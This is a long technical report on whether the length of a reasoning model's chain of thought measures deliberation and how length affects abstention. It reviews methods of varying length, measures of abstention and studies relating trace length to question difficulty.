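# Reasoning length as a measure of deliberation in language models, and its effect on abstention

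## Reasoning traces, abstention and the ways length is varied

A reasoning model is a language model that writes intermediate text before it gives a final answer. This text, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, can range from a few words to tens of thousands of tokens (a token is a word, a piece of a word, a number or a punctuation mark). Length is the easiest property of a trace to measure, and researchers and developers often use it as a measure of deliberation, assuming that a longer trace means the model thought harder.

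That reading matters for abstention, which means declining to give a definite answer because the model does not know it or because the question has none. A person who thinks carefully about a question sometimes concludes that they don't know the answer. If trace length measured deliberation in the same sense, longer reasoning should improve a model's choice between answering and abstaining, as well as its answers.

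In *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, Raschka (2026) advises against taking the term "reasoning model" literally. It refers to a model that outputs a step-by-step trace and doesn't imply human-like reasoning, though the vocabulary encourages that comparison. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) calls the science of interpreting these traces "far from settled".

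### How models came to reason at length

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token requires a pass through the network. The network takes in all the text so far and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software then draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the result.

Take a shop that has 7 packs of 12 pens and sells 5 pens. A model that must state the remainder at once has to multiply and subtract before it writes anything. A model that first writes "7 times 12 is 84" has the 84 in its input from then on, and only the subtraction remains. In symbols, for a question x the model draws a trace z and then an answer a:

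p(z, a | x) = p(z | x) · p(a | x, z)

The answer depends on everything in the trace z, and length is one of its many properties. Length is difficult to study mainly because it is hard to change without also changing the trace's other properties.

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, got ordinary models to write such text by showing them eight worked examples, with the steps written out, before each new problem. This more than doubled the largest models' scores on GSM8K, a set of math word problems, but the gain on single-step problems was tiny or negative. The researchers also tested whether the extra tokens alone explained the gain. In one control, the model wrote only a row of dots, one for each character in the equation it needed. In another, it wrote its reasoning after the answer. Both controls scored about the same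 as plain prompting, so the text's content and position mattered, and extra passes through the network did little by themselves. The dots are a limited test of this, because an equation has few characters and nobody had trained these models to use dots.

Two years later, developers began training models to produce traces. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) announced o1, a model trained with reinforcement learning, which raises the probability of outputs that earn a high reward. On the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics contest for American high school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems on average, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o solved 12%. OpenAI also reported that o1's accuracy rose steadily with the amount of computation it used while answering. The company hid the raw traces and showed users a summary.

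In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a full training recipe in *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025). The company trained a first version, R1-Zero, with rewards for a correct final answer and for putting the reasoning and the answer in the right format. The reward did not depend on length or on the quality of the reasoning, but accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and the average response grew steadily longer. The word "wait" also suddenly became more common as the model began to go back over its own steps.

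DeepSeek-AI presents the growth in response length as the model learning to solve problems with more thinking time. That may be right, but the training set-up also affected length. At step 8,200 the engineers doubled the maximum response from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and length and accuracy both jumped at that point. The training algorithm also affects length.

That algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which scores each sampled response against other responses to the same question. For every question DeepSeek sampled 16 responses and gave each a reward r. The advantage of a response is

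A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

where the mean and the standard deviation are those of the 16 rewards. Training then makes responses with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative one less probable, within limits on how far the model may move at once. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. If 4 of the 16 responses are correct, each correct one gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If only one is correct, its advantage is about 3.9. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out, dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that the model gets nearly all right or nearly all wrong. The same book notes that every token in a response receives the same advantage. In a correct response of 5,000 tokens, the detours gain probability along with the steps that mattered. *OR Else* (2026),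 a paper on a related training method, adds that a revised version called Dr. GRPO was designed to correct a bias that can favor longer responses. Growth in length under GRPO is therefore weak evidence that the added tokens were useful.

### Effort settings in current models

Most developers now let the user choose roughly how much a model reasons. OpenAI lists effort levels for its current models that run from "none" through "low", "medium" and "high" to "max", though few models accept all of them, and GPT-6.2 Astra rejects "none". Anthropic's models have up to five levels. Google first offered a token budget, which could range from 128 to 32,768 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google warns that the model may use more or fewer tokens than the budget. With Gemini 3, the company moved to named levels (Basu Mallick and Schmid, 2025, *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3*).

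None of these levels fixes a length. Anthropic's *Effort* describes the setting as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". At the same level a model writes more for a hard task than for an easy one, and at low effort it may skip the trace on simple tasks, according to Anthropic's *Adaptive thinking*. Anthropic also calibrated the levels of Claude Sonnet 5.5 differently from those of Sonnet 5, so "high" does not give the same amount of reasoning on both. A study that compares two models at "high" effort has therefore not matched them for length.

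Google's *Gemini thinking* explains that a cap on output, by contrast, stops the text at a set number of tokens without changing how much reasoning the model would otherwise do. If the cap falls in the middle of the trace, the user pays for the tokens and may get no answer. An evaluation that scores empty responses as abstentions would wrongly count these truncated responses as decisions not to answer.

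### Tokens, sentences and steps

Here is an invented trace for the question about the pens:

> There are 7 packs of 12 pens. 7 times 12 is 84. Taking away 5 leaves 79. Wait, let me check. 79 plus 5 is 84, so 79 is right.

If every word, number and punctuation mark is one token, the trace has 37 tokens. It has five sentences. It has three steps if a step is a calculation, and two if a step has to produce a new result, because the last calculation only confirms the one before. Now compare a terser trace:

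> 7 × 12 = 84. 84 − 5 = 79.

This trace has 12 tokens, two sentences and two steps. The first trace has three times as many tokens but the same number of new results.

A program can count tokens without judging the content, but the count depends on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, and tokenizers differ between model families. Steps are closer to what people mean by a line of reasoning, but someone has to decide where each one begins. "Step" can also have a looser meaning. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) told a model how many steps to take, where each step was a stretch of about 100 tokens. By that measure, the whole trace about pens is less than half a step. In the rest of this report, length means the number of tokens unless the text says otherwise.

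OpenAI and Google return a count of the reasoning tokens their commercial models use, but not the raw trace. The summaries they provide are different texts, so the length of a summary is not a measure of the length of the trace.

### Five ways to vary length

To test whether longer reasoning makes a model abstain less, researchers need reasoning traces of different lengths, which they get in five ways.

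The easiest method is to use natural variation in length. Because the software draws tokens at random, the same question asked twice yields traces of different lengths, and lengths vary even more between questions. Comparing traces across questions confounds length with difficulty. Comparing samples of one question avoids this, but a trace may still be long because the attempt went wrong early and the model kept starting over. The false start would then explain both the length and the wrong answer, and a shorter trace would not have helped. Muennighoff and colleagues tried a variant in which they sampled repeatedly until a trace fitted a set length, which selects short traces but does not shorten any. Natural variation can show that length correlates with an outcome and can suggest a cause, but it cannot establish one.

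Researchers can use the prompt to ask for a particular reasoning length. Muennighoff and colleagues tested a stated limit in tokens or in steps, and a general instruction to think for a short or a long time. Since the researcher chooses the instruction, any difference in outcome is an effect of the instruction, but less clearly an effect of length. The model may ignore the limit, so they also measured control, the share of runs whose length stayed within the set limits. The wording may also affect the outcome directly, since a request to think for a long time suggests that the question is hard. Abstention is very sensitive to wording. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, asked models to answer only when sure and otherwise to say "I don't know". GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 then abstained on more than 80%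 of the questions, and the researchers dropped the instruction for those two models.

Effort settings allow a cleaner comparison because the question and prompt stay the same while the level changes. But the result is again an effect of the whole setting, not just of reasoning length. Anthropic says its setting applies to every token in the response, including explanations and tool calls, so a model at low effort may also search less. That matters less in a test without tools, but the developer may still have trained the model to behave differently at each level in ways that a token count doesn't measure.

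Budget forcing changes the length of a trace by intervening while the model generates it. Muennighoff and colleagues introduced it with s1-32B, a model they had trained on 1,000 questions with reasoning traces. To shorten a trace, they insert the marker that ends the reasoning, optionally followed by the words "Final Answer:". To lengthen it, they suppress that marker when the model starts to end its reasoning, and add the word "Wait" instead. In their example, the model first counts two r's in "raspberry". After "Wait" is added, it rereads the question, counts again and gets three.

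Cutting a trace and extending it are not equivalent. Cutting shows what the model would answer from the first part of its own trace, although the model did not plan to stop there and may have been halfway through a calculation. The added "Final Answer:" also leaves little room for "I don't know", so using it in a study of abstention pushes the model toward answering. Extending a trace adds length but also hints that something is wrong. For s1-32B, it raised the AIME 2024 score from 50% to 57%, a gain of two problems on a 30-problem test. The gains flattened out after six extensions, and suppressing the end too often could send the model into repetitive loops. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) re-examined the method and attributed the rise in score with length mainly, perhaps entirely, to the cutting. Adding "Wait" gave inconsistent results, with the score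 rising at the fourth repetition and falling at the fifth. A score that climbs from a truncated trace up to the model's usual length shows that interrupting the model does harm, but it doesn't show whether going beyond that length helps.

Developers can also vary length through training, which changes the model rather than a single response. They can add a length reward, a term in the training reward that depends on how long the trace is, or train the model on long traces from another model. A model trained with a length reward should be compared with one that had the same training without it. Otherwise, the effects of length cannot be separated from those of skill, since training can change both, as it did in R1-Zero. Even with this comparison, the experiment measures the overall effect of the length reward, which may have changed more than the length of the traces.

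Studies often combine these methods. Zhao and colleagues used effort settings for some of their 14 models, token budgets for others, and budget forcing for the Qwen3 models and the small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The range is useful, but when results differ between models tested with different methods, the cause may be the models or the method.

### Abstention, safety refusal and unanswerable questions

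*Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of abstention, defines it broadly as refusing to answer a query, and traces the reasons for it to the query, the model's knowledge or human values. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) gives an example of each. The question "When did the film Casino Royale come out?" is ambiguous because more than one film has that title, and adding "2006" fixes it. The question "Who wrote the novel Starlight Reverie?" is about an invented book. The model should refuse a request for a tutorial on picking a front door lock because it is harmful.

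The last case differs from the others because the model may know how to pick a lock. It is clearer to call that a safety refusal and to keep the word "abstention" for cases where the model doesn't know the answer or the question is unanswerable. A question is unanswerable when no single answer fits it, for example because a needed fact is missing. If the shop sells "some" pens, nobody can work out how many remain. This is different from a question that has an answer the model doesn't know, though the distinction is not always sharp. Itai and colleagues class the question about the invented novel as a limit of the model's knowledge, but more knowledge would not help the model name the author of a book that doesn't exist.

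Abstention also comes in degrees. Wen and colleagues classify "I can't answer" followed by a guess as partial abstention. In most large studies, another language model classifies the replies. *AbstentionBench* (2025) instructs its judge model to count "I don't know", other expressions of high uncertainty, and replies that point out what is wrong with the question as abstention. An answer to the question exactly as written, without enough caveats, does not count. Part of any measured change in abstention may therefore be a change in how the model words its uncertainty.

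### Measuring the outcomes

In a hypothetical example, a test has 80 answerable and 20 unanswerable questions, and a model takes it twice, once with short traces and once with long ones.

| Outcome | Short traces | Long traces |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable, correct answer | 48 | 52 |
| Answerable, wrong answer | 20 | 24 |
| Answerable, abstained | 12 | 4 |
| Unanswerable, gave an answer | 6 | 12 |
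| Unanswerable, abstained | 14 | 8 |

Five measures come out of this table:

- Accuracy is the share of answerable questions that the model answers correctly, with abstentions counting as not correct. It rises from 48/80, or 60%, to 52/80, or 65%.
- Answer rate is the share of all questions on which the model gives an answer. It rises from 74% to 88%.
- Selective accuracy is the share of correct answers among the questions the model chose to answer. It falls from 48/74, or 65%, to 52/88, or 59%.
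- Hallucination rate is the share of all questions that the model answers incorrectly, and any definite answer to an unanswerable question counts as incorrect. It rises from 26% to 36%.
- Abstention recall is the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains. It falls from 70% to 40%.

The long traces raise accuracy but lower abstention recall, so no single measure is enough to judge them. A model that abstained on everything would have perfect abstention recall, no hallucinations and an accuracy of zero. For that reason Itai and colleagues pair abstention recall, which they call the abstention rate, with an over-abstention rate, the share of answerable questions on which the model abstains. In the table, the over-abstention rate falls from 15% to 5%, which is a real benefit of the long traces.

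Definitions also vary between papers. Zhao and colleagues grade every response against a reference answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Accuracy, hallucination rate and abstention rate therefore add up to 100%, so a model that answers more often must give more correct answers, more incorrect ones or both.

### Three claims about length

The statement that trace length measures deliberation can mean three things, and they need different evidence.

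- Length measures computation spent. For a given model this is close to true by construction, since every token costs a pass through the network. It says nothing about whether the computation was any use.
- Length measures effort suited to the question. Here the model has to write more where the question needs more and less where it does not. Muennighoff and colleagues relied on this when they used the token count of a trace as one sign of a problem's difficulty, and they stated openly that it was an assumption. A model that spends 5,000 tokens on the pens would be a counterexample, though its computation would be real enough.
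- More length improves the decision. This is a claim about cause, so it takes an intervention to test it. It can fail even when effort follows difficulty closely, if the model writes its longest traces on the hardest questions and then guesses.

For a model that may abstain, whether longer traces are an improvement also depends on the penalty for errors. If a correct answer earns one point, an abstention earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses c points, the short traces in the invented test score 48 − 26c and the long ones 52 − 36c, so the long traces are better only if c is below 0.4. A student guessing on an exam without penalties should therefore prefer the long traces, but a doctor checking a dose should not. Every problem on the AIME, a mathematics contest, has a whole number as its answer, so the rising curve that OpenAI published for o1 is evidence that more reasoning helps a model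 find answers that exist. It doesn't show what more reasoning does when the right response is to give no answer.

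## Does a longer trace mean a harder question?

If trace length measures effort suited to the question, a model should write longer traces for harder questions. Testing this requires a measure of difficulty that doesn't come from the trace. Researchers have used the time people take to answer a question, features of the question that the researchers control, and the number of operations an algorithm needs to solve it.

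In most studies, harder questions have longer traces on average. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025) reports that the model used fewer tokens on simple tasks and more on complex ones, though it sometimes reasoned too long on simple questions. Researchers disagree about why, and the pattern is much weaker for a single question than for an average over many.

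### Human response times

De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2025), in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, compared people's response times with the trace lengths of reasoning models, mainly DeepSeek-R1. They used seven tasks: arithmetic in numbers, arithmetic in words, syllogisms, formal logic, relational reasoning, intuitive reasoning and abstract structure mapping. For each problem, they averaged the times of only the people who solved it, so the comparison excludes people who gave up and questions that have no answer.

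Within the tasks, response time correlated with trace length at between 0.34 and 0.89. (A correlation of 1 means two quantities rise together in a straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relation.) *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1's average correlation was 0.57 within tasks and 0.97 across tasks.

The 0.97 correlation compares task averages, so it shows that the tasks that take people longest also produce the longest traces. But an abstract puzzle differs from an arithmetic problem in many ways besides difficulty, including how much there is to read and write out. The within-task correlation is a better test because it shows whether the syllogisms that take people longer also produce longer traces. That correlation is 0.57, so human time accounts for about a third of the variation in trace length.

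Hu and Wang then ran two open models from OpenAI, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, at three effort levels on six reasoning tasks. They found that the level did not change how closely trace length followed human response times. Higher settings produce longer traces, but trace length apparently does not track difficulty any better.

Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) objected to the original study in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*. On 12 of the study's addition problems, GPT-OSS-120B used about as many tokens for single-digit numbers as for two-digit numbers, while people took longer over the two-digit ones. They suggest that developers train models on data in which harder problems come with longer demonstrations, so a model may reproduce that pattern without adjusting its computation to difficulty.

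Twelve sums are a small sample, and both kinds may be equally easy for a model of that size, since what is difficult for people need not be difficult for a model. The point about imitation is harder to dismiss. Davidson (2026), in *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty*, replies that many models, including DeepSeek-R1, also learned from rewards for correct solutions, which can affect trace length without any examples to copy. For someone who only wants to rank questions, where the pattern came from matters less than whether it holds on questions unlike the training data.

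### Difficulty set in advance

Davidson tested this on a task with no correct answers. Each of 1,854 adults in the United States saw 15 pairs of invented social media posts and chose the post in each pair that was more likely to violate a hate speech policy. Six reasoning models judged the same pairs. If one post contains a severe slur and the other contains none, the judge can decide by the slur alone, but if both contain the same slur, the judge has to weigh other details, such as the topic or the replies. Davidson assigned the slurs at random and kept the pairs similar in length, so longer questions can't explain longer traces.

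When both posts had the same slur, people took 31% longer, and the models' traces were 51% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) to 306% (Qwen 3.5 9B) longer. Because Davidson controlled the difficulty, this is evidence that difficulty lengthens traces, at least for close comparisons like these.

The correlation between response time and trace length, however, depends heavily on how many decisions go into each average:

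| How Davidson grouped the pairs | Groups | Correlation across the six models | Highest correlation to expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not grouped | 27,071 single pairs | 0.15–0.19 | about 0.26 |
| By slurs, topics and user identities | 4,284 | 0.35–0.41 | 0.43 |
| By slurs and topics | 420 | 0.74–0.80 | 0.88 |
| By slurs | 28 | 0.85–0.93 | 0.99 |

Only one person judged each pair, and that person may have read slowly or looked away from the screen. The low correlation for single pairs therefore reflects noisy human times as well as noisy traces, and it can't show how well one trace measures the difficulty of one question. The last column allows for the noise in the human times. For single pairs, its figure is what a predictor could reach from the main effects of the features Davidson varied. When Davidson grouped the pairs at random instead, the correlation stayed between 0.14 and 0.19, so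 averaging alone does not produce the high figures.

Davidson also found that models chose the same post as the human judge 51–63% of the time, depending on the model, in the fifth of pairs with the longest traces, and 75–95% of the time in the fifth with the shortest. Chance agreement would be about 50%, so a long trace was a useful warning that a person might decide differently. That doesn't mean the model's choice was worse, since there was no right answer.

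Size is another way to control difficulty. Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, tested five models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. The models had to add n numbers, check whether n brackets nest properly, decide whether a string of n binary digits has an even number of ones, or find the item at a given position in a list of n numbers. The researchers increased n from 2 to 500, with 100 random problems at each size. Among correct answers, the average output length L roughly followed a power law:

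L(n) = A · n^α

In the list task, α was between 0.52 and 0.57, so doubling the list made the output 1.43 to 1.48 times as long. Larger models could solve larger problems but did not use systematically fewer tokens.

The average includes only correct answers, and the chance of a correct answer fell roughly exponentially with n, so at large n the average describes only the problems that a model still managed to solve. A larger n also makes the question longer. A model that copies out the list before answering will write more for a longer list, however easy the item is to find. Davidson's experiment doesn't have this problem, so it is better evidence that difficulty itself has an effect.

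The pattern also appears on a broader set of questions. In *GIM* (2026), a benchmark whose tasks each combine several cognitive domains, the average number of tokens grew approximately exponentially with a question's fitted difficulty score. That average covers every model and effort level tested, and it includes the tokens in the question as well as those in the output. The result shows that harder questions use more tokens on average, but it doesn't establish that a particular long trace came from a hard question.

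### Mazes unlike the training data

Unlike these studies, Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025) controlled what their model learned from. In *Performative Thinking?*, they trained a small model on a task where every problem has an exact difficulty.

The task was to find a route through a maze on a 30-by-30 grid. To produce the training traces, the researchers solved each maze with A*, a standard search algorithm, and recorded its operations. A* starts at the first cell and keeps a list of cells it has reached but not yet explored. For each cell it computes

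f = g + h

where g is the number of moves from the start and h is an estimate of the number still needed, in this case the distance to the goal along rows and columns, ignoring walls. The algorithm explores the cell with the lowest f, adds that cell's neighbors to the list and repeats until it reaches the goal. The trace has one entry for each cell added and one for each cell explored, so its length is proportional to the work that A* does.

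The researchers trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, from scratch on 500,000 mazes with their traces and routes. The model had about 380 million parameters and a vocabulary of only 944 tokens. Wilson's algorithm generated all the training mazes. On 1,000 new mazes from the same algorithm, the model found a correct route 80% of the time, and its trace lengths visibly followed those of the A* traces.

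They then gave it 100 grids with no obstacles. It produced a valid route on only 5, and its trace lengths had very little relation to those of A*. On some of the easiest grids, it reached the 32,000-token limit without giving a route. They also tested it on mazes from four other generators. On mazes in the style of an earlier project called Searchformer, the relation between trace length and A*'s work disappeared.

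Palod and colleagues infer that trace length depends on how similar a problem is to the training data, not on how much computation it requires. If the model had learned to run A*, it should have written a short trace for any maze that A* solves quickly, no matter which generator made the maze. But its traces had the right length only for mazes like those it was trained on, which suggests that it was approximately recalling traces from its training data.

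The model failed on 95 of the 100 open grids, so another possible explanation is that it learned part of the procedure but couldn't follow it on unfamiliar grids. The point at which the trace stops could then be more or less arbitrary, so length would track difficulty only when the model can do the task. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations, but under both of them length is least reliable on unfamiliar questions, which are often the ones where a model should consider abstaining.

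It is less clear whether results from a 380-million-parameter model apply to large ones. The main difference is probably training rather than size. The small model learned only by imitating traces, without any reward for correct answers, and saw only mazes from one generator. A large reasoning model has learned from far more varied text, so few questions will be as unfamiliar to it as an open grid was to the maze model. Davidson's posts were also unlike the mathematics and coding problems that developers typically use to train reasoning, and trace length still tracked difficulty there, though the models may have learned a general tendency to write more about close comparisons. The maze experiment shows that a correlation on familiar problems can vanish on unfamiliar ones, but whether this happens in a given large model has to be tested on that model.

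### Puzzles beyond a model's ability

Large models have failed in a different way on puzzles that were too hard for them. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), researchers at Apple, gave reasoning models four kinds of puzzle at increasing sizes. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution takes 2^n − 1 moves, which is 7 moves for 3 disks and 1,023 for 10. The other puzzles involved jumping checkers, crossing a river and stacking blocks.

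The models, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, wrote longer traces as the puzzles grew, until the puzzles approached the size at which accuracy collapsed. From there the traces became shorter, although the models had plenty of tokens left. A trace of medium length could therefore come from a moderately hard puzzle or from one far beyond the model's ability.

Lawsen replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) that the test caused some of the failures. The models had to write out every move, and some outputs included a note that the list was being cut short. A 15-disk puzzle takes 32,767 moves, which at ten tokens per move is more than 300,000 tokens, and the limit was 64,000. When Lawsen asked for a short program to print the moves instead, models did well at 15 disks. Lawsen also pointed out that the river puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs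 of people if the boat holds only three. The Apple study counted such cases as failures.

The output limit doesn't explain every failure, since models were already failing by 10 disks, which need only about 10,000 tokens at the same rate. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues (2025) asked for the moves in small batches, and models still failed at around eight disks. They agreed with Lawsen about the river puzzle, where models solved cases with more than 100 pairs once only solvable versions were used.

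The traces were still shorter, but these replies change how to interpret them. A model may be right to stop if the full list won't fit or the puzzle can't be solved, but it is making a mistake if it stops early on a puzzle it could solve. Both cases produce a short trace on a large puzzle, so researchers can't distinguish them by token count.

More recent models vary a lot in how their output length changes as problems get harder. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) tested whether models can work out if a statement follows from a set of facts and rules, at increasing depths of reasoning. Output from Qwen3.5 kept growing up to the deepest problems, while output from Kimi-K2.6 peaked at a depth of about 16 and then declined. Output from Qwen3.6-27B peaked at a depth of 8 to 10 and then fell to about 40,000 tokens. That is roughly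 half the test's limit, so the limit doesn't explain this model's decline.

GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro stayed below 20,000 tokens at every depth, and their traces grew only modestly as depth increased. The paper takes this as a sign that they use their reasoning budget efficiently. That may be so, but trace length that hardly changes with depth is a poor way to tell a deep problem from a shallow one.

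### Length changes while the question stays the same

Trace length can vary widely between runs of the same question, so it doesn't measure difficulty alone. In *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran each of 60 AIME problems six times on GPT-5.2, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash. On average, the longest of the six runs used 2.6 times as many reasoning tokens as the shortest. The largest ratio was 9.7, from GPT-5 Mini. For GPT-5.2 it was 2.9 and for Gemini 3 Flash 2.0. The standard deviation of a single problem's token count averaged 29% of the mean.

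Differences between models are larger still. On a probability problem about a lottery, GPT-5.2 used about 500 reasoning tokens and Gemini 3 Flash used more than 11,000. Both got the right answer by a similar method. A 5,000-token trace would be very long for GPT-5.2 but short for Gemini 3 Flash, so any ranking of questions by trace length must use traces from a single model.

A rough calculation shows how much run-to-run variation matters for such a ranking. Suppose one question draws traces 45% longer on average than another, about the effect of doubling the list in Laber and colleagues' experiment. Suppose also that each question's trace lengths follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 29% of their mean. Then comparing one trace per question ranks the two correctly about 81% of the time, and comparing averages of six traces each does so about 98% of the time. If the true difference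 is only 10%, those figures fall to 59% and 72%.

More runs don't help when something other than difficulty shifts all of them in the same direction. Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026), in *Reasoning Shift*, found that irrelevant context does this. They gave five models the same problems in different surroundings: alone, after a long passage from Shakespeare's plays, as the second question in a chat, or together with another problem. These are some of their results:

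| Model and test | Context | Reasoning tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B, olympiad mathematics | Problem alone | 28,771 | 74.5% |
| | After Shakespeare | 16,415 | 67.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, olympiad mathematics | Problem alone | 24,180 | 73.8% |
| | After Shakespeare | 11,876 | 64.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview, graduate-level science | Problem alone | 12,927 | 89.6% |
| | Second question in a chat | 3,334 | 88.7% |

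The last drop, 74%, was the largest in the study, yet the model's accuracy barely fell. Traces became shorter in nearly every combination of model and context, although those of Kimi K2 Thinking became slightly longer when a mathematics problem came second in a chat. In the two mathematics examples in the table, the Shakespeare passage made the problems harder, in that the models failed more often. If trace length measured difficulty, the traces should have become longer, but they became much shorter.

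Most of the lost text came from the end of the trace. In Qwen3-32B's traces on a set of mathematics problems, the part up to the first candidate answer shrank by 12.4%, while the part after it, where the model checks its answer, shrank by 36.1%.

The researchers confirmed that the context was responsible by removing the last 64 tokens from finished traces and having the model generate them again, with different amounts of irrelevant text before the question. The model ended its reasoning within the 64 tokens in 21% of cases with no irrelevant text and in 46% with 16,000 tokens of it. Between the same two conditions, the share of continuations containing "Wait" fell from 11% to 5%. The traces were identical up to the cut, so their content can't explain the difference.

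They also forced extra self-checks by inserting "Wait", the word used in budget forcing. How well these checks worked depended on the irrelevant context as well as on the trace itself. Adding the missing tokens back therefore doesn't guarantee the same quality of checking, and two traces of equal length may not represent equal effort.

### When length can rank questions

Trace length is useful for ranking kinds of questions by difficulty when all the traces come from one model at one effort setting, with similar context before each question. Each average should cover several runs or many similar questions, and the questions should be of a type the model can usually handle. Under those conditions, the operator of a moderation system could use average trace length to find which categories of posts should go to a human reviewer, which is close to what Davidson proposes.

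A single trace is much weaker evidence. Its length can distinguish questions that differ greatly in difficulty, but when two questions are similarly hard, which one gets the longer trace depends partly on chance. Trace lengths from a fresh chat are also not comparable with those from the middle of a long conversation, even for the same model and question.

Some models write less on questions beyond their ability than on questions they can barely solve, so a short trace may mean that the question was easy or that the model made no progress. Averaging trace lengths can't remove this ambiguity. A system that abstained whenever the trace was long would abstain on many questions the model could have solved and still answer some that the model couldn't.

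## What a token count leaves out about the model's computation

A token count gives every token equal weight, but the answer in the trace about pens may depend on what the network computes to produce "84" and hardly at all on what it computes to produce "is". Researchers have tried to identify which computations matter to the answer by looking inside the network, cutting traces short, labeling their steps and editing them.

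### What one more token adds

A model has a fixed number of layers, and every pass runs through them in order. With 36 layers, a single pass can do only 36 stages of work in sequence, although each layer does much in parallel. When the model writes a token, the next pass takes that token in at the first layer and has another 36 stages to build on it.

A token can also help the model even when its text is meaningless. At each position, the layers compute internal values, called hidden states, that later passes can use, according to a discussion on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. But a layer can use only what the layers below it computed at earlier positions. Hidden states therefore allow more computation in parallel, while only the written token carries a result from the last layer back to the first.

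Some problems need steps done in order. Suppose a ball is under one of five cups and someone swaps pairs of cups many times. The ball's position after each swap depends on its position before, and no known method finds its final position in a fixed number of stages, however many swaps there are, without an enormous amount of parallel work. By contrast, a machine can find out whether any two numbers in a list add up to ten by checking all the pairs at once.

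*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) summarizes the relevant proofs. For an input of size n, a transformer that answers immediately can do no more than a circuit of depth O(1) and size poly(n). As the input grows, the amount of parallel work increases but the number of sequential stages stays fixed. The problems such circuits can solve form the class TC⁰, and the cup problem is widely believed to lie outside it. A model that writes enough intermediate steps can solve problems beyond TC⁰. A polynomial number of uninformative tokens doesn't make this possible, because they make the circuit larger but no deeper.

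Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, points out that this result concerns what traces make possible. It doesn't establish that a real trace uses that capacity. A 5,000-token trace could contain anywhere from three to thousands of steps that build on each other.

### Computation over meaningless tokens

Pfau and colleagues also tested whether a model can use the extra parallel computation that uninformative tokens allow. They trained a transformer with four layers and 34 million parameters to decide whether a list of two-digit entries contains three whose first digits and second digits each add up to a number ending in zero. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three entries qualify, since 1 + 7 + 2 and 0 + 3 + 7 both equal 10. On the longer lists, models that had to answer immediately did poorly, even with five times as much training. With a row of dots between the list and the answer,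 the model reached 100% accuracy. The model can use each dot's position to add one pair of entries, and the next layer can look for a third entry that completes the sum.

The model needed special training data to learn to use filler tokens (dots). The data included traces that split the problem into parallel sums. Traces in which later steps depended on earlier ones did not teach it this skill. Commercial models of the time, such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 2, gained nothing from filler tokens.

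More recent models do gain from filler tokens. Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (2025) reports that counting text raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 45% to 51% on mathematics problems that it had to answer without a reasoning trace. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) found a larger effect on small systems of equations, where filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61%. On sums of two recalled facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, the same model's accuracy rose only from 21% to 24%. Filler placed before the question did not help.

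Brauer and colleagues could read intermediate results from the hidden states at the filler positions. On problems that add a number to a recalled fact, they also copied those states from one question into another. With 100 dots as filler, the model gave the other question's answer outright 13% of the time, so the answer depends partly on what the model computes at those positions. When the model wrote out its steps, each intermediate value appeared in the hidden states just before the model wrote it. With dots, the values instead appeared in the same order by layer as in a single pass, spread across more positions.

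A token count doesn't measure how many of the model's steps built on earlier ones. A hundred dots and a hundred words of calculation are about the same length and take about the same number of forward passes, but the dots add only parallel work, and a reader can't find the model's steps in them.

### The deep-thinking ratio

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, propose to measure effort by how late in the network the model arrives at each token. Normally only the last layer's output becomes a prediction. The researchers apply the same final conversion to every layer's hidden state, which gives a probability distribution p_l over the vocabulary for each layer l. They then compare it with the distribution p_L of the last layer, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

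D_l = H(½p_L + ½p_l) − ½H(p_L) − ½H(p_l)

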